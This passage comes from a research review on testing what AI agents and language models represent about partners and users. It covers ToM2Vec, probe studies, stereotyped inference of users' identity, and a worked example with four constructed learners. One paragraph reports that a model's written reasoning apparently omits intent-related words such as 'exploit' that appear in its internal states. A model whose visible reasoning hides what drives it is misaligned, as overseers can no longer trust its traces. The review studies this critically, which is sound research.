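If ẑ_k is the ego agent's vector and z_k the partner's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=1-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\cos(\hat z_k,z_k)$$

which is 0 when all ten point in the same direction. During play, the ego agent first produces its vectors and then reasons and acts with them in its context. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy to describe its partner's reasoning in words.

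| Task | Untrained | Trained with words | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| Hanabi, out of 25 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Decrypto, games won as decoder | 10.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |

An agent given its partner's actual next action and intent scored 117.7 in Overcooked. ToM2Vec achieved 52% of the gain available from that knowledge, and the version with words achieved 13%. In the other three tasks, the advantage of vectors over words could be due to chance. None of Sivakumaran and colleagues' tests of deal rates supports their claim that the negotiation result is significantly better than all the alternatives, even against the untrained model (p = 0.078). The Overcooked gains carried over to unfamiliar partners, averaging 17.3 points with GPT-5.4 and about 8 with Gemma 4.

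The vectors do seem to reflect what a partner intends at the moment. In one kitchen, the partner started halfway between the onions and the dishes. As it walked towards the dishes, the ego agent's vectors made reasoning about fetching a dish more probable and reasoning about onions less probable. ToM2Vec also identified the partner's current subtask from six options more often than the untrained model did (62.3% against 53.0%). The version with words scored 59.3%, but with 300 questions, the 3-point gap between it and ToM2Vec could be chance.

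There is less reason to think the vectors capture lasting traits. The training partner was always a copy of the ego agent, so the agent could do well by working out what it would think in the partner's place, without learning how one partner differs from another.

ToM2Vec improves scores in Overcooked, but its vectors are harder to check than written notes. A researcher can't compare ten vectors directly with a partner's behaviour, as they could compare the label "aggressive" with a raise rate. They have to train a probe, with all the controls that requires, or score candidate descriptions, as in the kitchen with the onions and dishes. Both methods test only ideas the researcher has already had, whereas a written note can contain an unexpected one. Researchers can still easily swap the vectors to test whether the ego agent uses them. If it does, it should fetch a dish itself when it receives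 the vectors from an episode in which the partner went for onions. This test is needed because training changed the whole network, so the better scores may not come from the vectors.

### Whether stated and internal models agree

A model's written notes about an opponent are good evidence only if they match what guides its play. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared three open-weight models' answers about hidden features of a game with what linear probes decoded from the models' internal activations. The probes were more accurate for four of the five features, including how often an opponent chose each action and which card it held. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on the true answers and the models were not.

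Sobotka and colleagues then calculated what the models would have earned in two-action games if they had responded as well as possible to the decoded beliefs. They would have earned more than they actually did in about 95% of games. The researchers conclude that the models turn accurate beliefs into actions poorly. But the decoded beliefs were about how often the opponent chose each action, and a linear predictor given only the game record estimated this almost as well as the probe. The models clearly failed to use information that was easy to obtain, but it is less clear whether they had formed a belief and then ignored it.

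Steering the models' internal beliefs moved their play towards the intended target in around 70% of these games, against 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt had a stronger effect on play but did not reliably raise payoffs. Swapping notes may therefore be a more sensitive test than changing a feature inside the network, but it tests something different, since a model may follow a note it would never have written. Newer models may also behave differently. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely disappeared in two-action games but returned in games with three actions.

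These models had to answer with a single letter. By contrast, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before each move of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each sentence of that reasoning, the researchers measured which of five opponent types the model would name and which move it would choose. The table shows the results at the end of the reasoning.

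| Opponent | Correctly identified | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 96% | 0.94 |
| Plays at random | 26% | 0.87 |
| Defects forever after one defection | 21% | 0.88 |
| Copies the model's last move | 51% | 0.35 |

The model usually settled on an opponent type before choosing a move, and changes in its belief predicted later changes in its move better than the reverse. The researchers also deleted single sentences from the model's written reasoning and measured the effect on its predictions for the rest of the text. In one round, deleting the remark that the opponent had consistently cooperated affected later sentences about who the opponent was, so the written reasoning had some influence on the model's conclusions. But the model played well against random opponents without recognising them, because defecting is the best reply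 to them and also what the model tended to do when unsure.

Its worst results came against the copier. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong type, its reasoning had included the right type earlier. Tirapongprasert and colleagues see this as a failure of reasoning, and they may often be right. But the model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, its own defections had made the copier look exactly like an opponent that always defects.

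Written reasoning can also leave things out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that estimates which words a network's intermediate layers make likely. In 74% of rounds, words such as "exploit" appeared in these estimates but never in the text. This figure may be too high, because the method counted a word if it was among the top 20 candidates at any position, a standard that is easy to meet in a long text.

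### What models infer about their users

In a conversation, a language model's partner is its user. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read users' age, gender, education and socio-economic status from Llama-2-Chat, with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier using only short sequences of words from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations came from models playing users with given attributes, so the wording revealed those attributes. Garg notes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users.

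In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) varied users' stated identity separately from stereotyped cues about it. In their constructed conversations, users either stated their identity or did not, then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The probes were trained only on introductions, so they could not rely on stereotyped topics. When users had not stated their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe predicted "Asian" from Gemma 2 in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

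Some stereotypes overrode what users had said about themselves. Llama's probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the topics clashed with the stated gender. The percentages are uncertain because a probe trained on introductions may misclassify later turns. In neutral conversations, the probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards classifying users as children. But Gemma's behaviour also suggests that stereotypes had an effect. When the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, between 8% and 26% more of its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped gender.

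Asking the models directly would have missed most of this. When users had not stated their identity, at most 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" named the stereotyped group. Steering the models towards a user's stated identity largely corrected their internal representation of that user. For users who had stated none, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards "no information", and the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions.

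A writer's style can affect a language model more than an explicit cue such as a name. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that a probe on a small Llama model distinguished wording associated with women from wording associated with men with 98.8% accuracy, but identified the gender of the name at the end of the message with only 71.7% accuracy. Of the two, only the wording changed the model's replies.

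A model can also represent an identity fairly accurately but hardly use it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral-7B descriptions of survey respondents. In parts of the network, groups with similar real opinions had similar internal states, with correlations of up to 0.63. But replacing a respondent's entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.

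## A worked assessment with three learners

The tests are easiest to compare on learners whose contents are known in advance, so this section uses a constructed example. The partners follow fixed rules, each learner stores exactly what its description states, and the results can be calculated by hand.

In every round, a partner chooses between a safe amount s and a gamble with equal chances of paying 10 or nothing. Cautious partners value money by its square root, so the gamble is worth (½√10)² = 2.5 to them, and they take any safe amount above that. Neutral partners value money at face value and take any safe amount above 5. Half the partners are cautious and half are neutral, and none makes mistakes. The learner predicts each choice and then sees it. In training, s is always 4, so cautious partners take the safe amount and neutral partners gamble.

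- Learner A stores how often a partner has played safe, as a share of all rounds, and predicts the partner's more common choice.
- Learner B stores the probability that a partner is cautious, and predicts what such a partner would do with the amount on offer.
- Learner C stores only which training partner it is facing, and looks up that partner's usual choice in a table.

B starts with no evidence about its partner, so it sets c, its probability that the partner is cautious, to 0.5. It then updates c by Bayes' rule after each choice. *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* (Devaine and Daunizeau, 2017) uses the same rule to model how people infer another person's attitude to risk, delay or effort. In the constructed game, one choice at s = 4 moves c to 1 or 0.

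B's two thresholds, 2.5 and 5, are part of its design. It could not have learned them in training, because any pair with one threshold below 4 and one above fits every choice made at s = 4. A neural network would need more varied offers to do as well as B.

### The results

The percentages in the table are shares of correct answers.

| Test | A (count) | B (attitude to risk) | C (identity) |
|---|---|---|---|
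| Known partners, s = 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe for the trait, known partners | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe for the trait, partners left out of the probe's training | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| New partners, s = 4, after one round | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Known partners, s = 2, before any feedback | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Known partners, s = 6, before any feedback | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Safe amounts at which a memory swap changes the prediction | All | Only 2.5 to 5 | All |
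| Verdict on a new partner seen only at s = 2 | "Gambler" | Undecided | None |

Neither training performance nor a simple probe can distinguish the learners. C's memory has one slot per partner, so a probe can memorize each partner's trait, and leaving some partners out of the probe's training reveals this. No control of this kind can distinguish A from B, because after training, A's record and B's probability are both 1 for every cautious partner and 0 for every neutral one. A and B differ only in how they turn those numbers into predictions.

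Real data can come close to this. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* measured people's attitude to risk in a gambling task in two ways, by fitting a utility function to their choices and by counting how often they gambled compared with a risk-neutral player. The two measures correlated at 0.963, so a probe trained on either would probably do well on the other.

Testing with new partners at s = 4 eliminates C, which has no entry for them. A and B both need one round with a new partner and predict correctly after that. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* (Seon and Chung, 2025) describes an experiment with people that stops at about this point. Its 43 participants predicted whether a risk-averse and a risk-seeking partner would choose safe or risky options. They learned to tell the two apart and still did so in ten final rounds, when the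 lack of feedback ruled out further learning. But someone who remembered only that one partner gambled more often would also have predicted more gambles from that partner. To test whether participants had learned an attitude to risk, one would add offers so good or so bad that both partners would respond alike, and check whether participants predicted the same choice from both.

### Moving the safe amount

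At s = 2 every partner gambles, and at s = 6 every partner plays safe. Learners A and C still predict what each partner did at s = 4, so at s = 2 they are right about every neutral partner and wrong about every cautious one, and at s = 6 the reverse. Their average score is 50%, the same as guessing would give, but splitting the score by kind of partner shows that their errors are systematic.

Feedback can hide it too. If A has seen a cautious partner play safe ten times, the partner must gamble eleven times at s = 2 before gambling becomes the more common choice in A's record. A version of A that remembered only the last round would recover after one mistake, as it would after a change of partner. It would therefore score 98% with cautious partners over 50 rounds at s = 2.

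Mixing the offers gives another test without new amounts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) says that a model that has learned the true state of its world should treat inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states differently. A fails the first requirement because a cautious partner seen twice at s = 4 has a record of 100% safe, while one seen at 4 and then at 2 has a record of 50%. It fails the second because a neutral partner seen at 6 and then at 4 also has a record of 50%, so A cannot tell it from the second cautious partner. B identifies all three partners correctly.

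### Swapping memories

The swap replaces a learner's memory of a cautious partner with its memory of a neutral one. *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for such experiments, calls this an interchange intervention. At s = 4, the swap changes every learner's prediction from "safe" to "gamble". This is little evidence for anything, since the prediction has to come from the memory somehow. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises the same objection to its own result. Swapping a language model's full internal state just before it mentioned an answer strongly affected what it mentioned, but the paper notes that this state must contain whatever the model needs to produce its next word.

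The swap is more informative at s = 6, where cautious and neutral partners both play safe. B therefore predicts "safe" before and after the swap, but A changes its prediction to "gamble" because the neutral partner gambled in training.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) scores swaps in a similar way. In one of its problems, a model has reached the number 2 and is about to add 3. The researchers replace its internal state with one from another problem, which had reached 12 and whose final answer was 11. The model should answer 15 if the swap carries over the intermediate number, and 11 if it only copies the other problem's answer. None of the 24 combinations of layer and position, tried on 16 pairs of problems, produced the intended answer. For partners, applying the neutral partner's attitude to the current offer gives "safe" at s = 6, while repeating that partner's old choice gives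 "gamble". A swap at s = 4 cannot separate the two, because both give "gamble".

### When a learner should stay undecided

Suppose the learners meet new partners and see them only at s = 2. Everyone gambles, so c stays at 0.5 however long this continues, and A records everyone as a gambler. If the offer then rises to 4, both learners are right half the time, B because it guesses and A because half the partners gamble at that offer. Their accuracy is the same, so the researcher has to compare their confidence. Suppose A estimates probabilities by adding one imaginary choice of each kind to its counts. After ten gambles, it gives "safe" a probability of 1/12. Its average logarithmic loss at s = 4 is then 1.29, compared with 0.69 for B.

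B's indecision is correct only because these partners never make mistakes. In Devaine and Daunizeau's model, people choose the better option more reliably when it is better by a wider margin:

$$P(\text{gamble})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(V_{\text{gamble}}-V_{\text{safe}})}}$$

where V is the value of an option to the partner and β sets how reliable the partner is. With β = 1 for both kinds, a neutral partner gambles 95% of the time at s = 2, because the gamble is worth 5 to it. A cautious partner gambles only 54% of the time, because √2 ≈ 1.41 is close to the 1.58 at which it values the gamble. One gamble should then raise the probability of "neutral" to 64%, and five in a row to 94%. A researcher who still expected B to stay undecided would fail it for reasoning correctly. The expected answer has to come from an ideal observer who makes the same assumptions about mistakes.

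### A fourth learner

Learner D stores one number for each partner, the safe amount at which that partner stops taking this gamble. Economists call this number a switching point and usually measure it with a price list, a table in which one option improves from row to row until the person prefers it. D's number is 2.5 for cautious partners and 5 for neutral ones, and D works out which number applies to a partner the same way B does. It gets the same result as B on every test so far, including the mixed offers and the swap. But D stores nothing about how a partner values money, so it has no basis for predicting choices between other prizes.

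The researcher needs a different gamble to expose D, and some gambles won't work. D might treat its number as a share of the top prize, 25% for a cautious partner and 50% for a neutral one. For a gamble on 20 or nothing, those shares give 5 and 10, which are the true switching points, so D passes again. An even gamble on 16 or 4 is worth 9 to the cautious partner and 10 to the neutral one, but D predicts that they will switch at 4 and 8. If the safe amount is 8.5, both partners gamble, as B predicts, while D predicts "safe" for both.

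Studies of people give good reason to worry about learners like D. In *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) examined a widely used list of ten choices between two gambles, in which the prizes stay fixed and the odds of the better prize rise from 10% to 100%. Someone who values money at face value and takes the odds as they are switches gambles at the fifth choice. If the same person distorted the odds in a typical way, they would switch at the sixth and so look averse to risk. Drichoutis and Lusk designed a second list that keeps the odds even and changes the prizes, and found that the two lists together predicted other choices better.

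Csermely and Rabas (2017), in *How to reveal people's preferences*, compared nine kinds of list calibrated so that a person with one consistent attitude to risk should get the same score on each, but scores varied from list to list. They also point out that a switching point gives only a range for the underlying attitude. In the constructed game, a partner that gambles at 2 and plays safe at 4 could value money by raising it to any power between about 0.43 and 0.76. The tests at 2, 4 and 6 therefore can't confirm that a partner uses the square root, and the researcher would need smaller steps to narrow the range.

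B distinguishes only two kinds of partner, so it would mistake the pessimist described earlier, who also switches at 2.5 on this gamble, for a cautious partner. *Representation in large language models* requires that a representation not be tied to a single task. Unlike D, B still meets this requirement, at least for changes of prize among cautious and neutral partners.

### Planets and board games

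Trained networks can resemble D. Vafa and colleagues trained one on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. When they searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five left out the distance between planet and sun. They also took networks trained on the board game Othello and trained them further to reconstruct the board from the moves played. The reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had apparently retained the information they needed to predict a legal next move, much as D retains what it needs for one gamble.

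Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure with planets to the input format, which cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols. They gave their own networks continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each received. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the orbit almost perfectly and the force less well (R² of about 0.9). With two positions, these results were reversed. The 100-position network, which seems to have fitted ellipses, also predicted the orbits better, so choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would have favoured it over the force-based one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with truly new situations. However, limiting the network to a short history would not suit most ego agents, which need a long memory to learn about their partners.

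### What to report

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised and the other is not. Only a magnet reveals the difference. A report should therefore name the tests the researcher tried and the explanations those tests could not separate.

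Researchers often leave this unclear. Joshi and colleagues used a language model to compare 186 claims from 50 papers on how neural networks work internally with the evidence for those claims. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This figure is rough, since it ranged from 34% to 66% when they repeated the comparison with other language models. Their proposed checklist covers, among other things, whether the evidence shows an association or the effect of an intervention, which alternative explanations remain, and where the claim stops applying.

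The version below adapts it to partner models. Its entries describe B as tested in the results table, before the gamble on 16 or 4.

| Item to report | Entry for learner B |
|---|---|
| Trait claimed | Attitude to risk |
| Partners | Cautious and neutral in equal numbers, without mistakes; the new partners are of the same two kinds |
| Games | Even gamble on 10 or nothing; s = 4 in training, other safe amounts in testing |
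| What an ideal observer could know | The kind of partner after one round at s = 4; nothing about it after any number of rounds at s = 2 |
| Association | A probe reads the trait, including for partners left out of its training |
| Intervention | A memory swap changes predictions only for s between 2.5 and 5 |
| Behaviour | Correct at s = 2 and s = 6 before any feedback, for each kind of partner |
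| Explanations excluded | Count of safe choices; identity |
| Explanations remaining | A switching point for this gamble |
| Scope | This gamble and these two kinds of partner |
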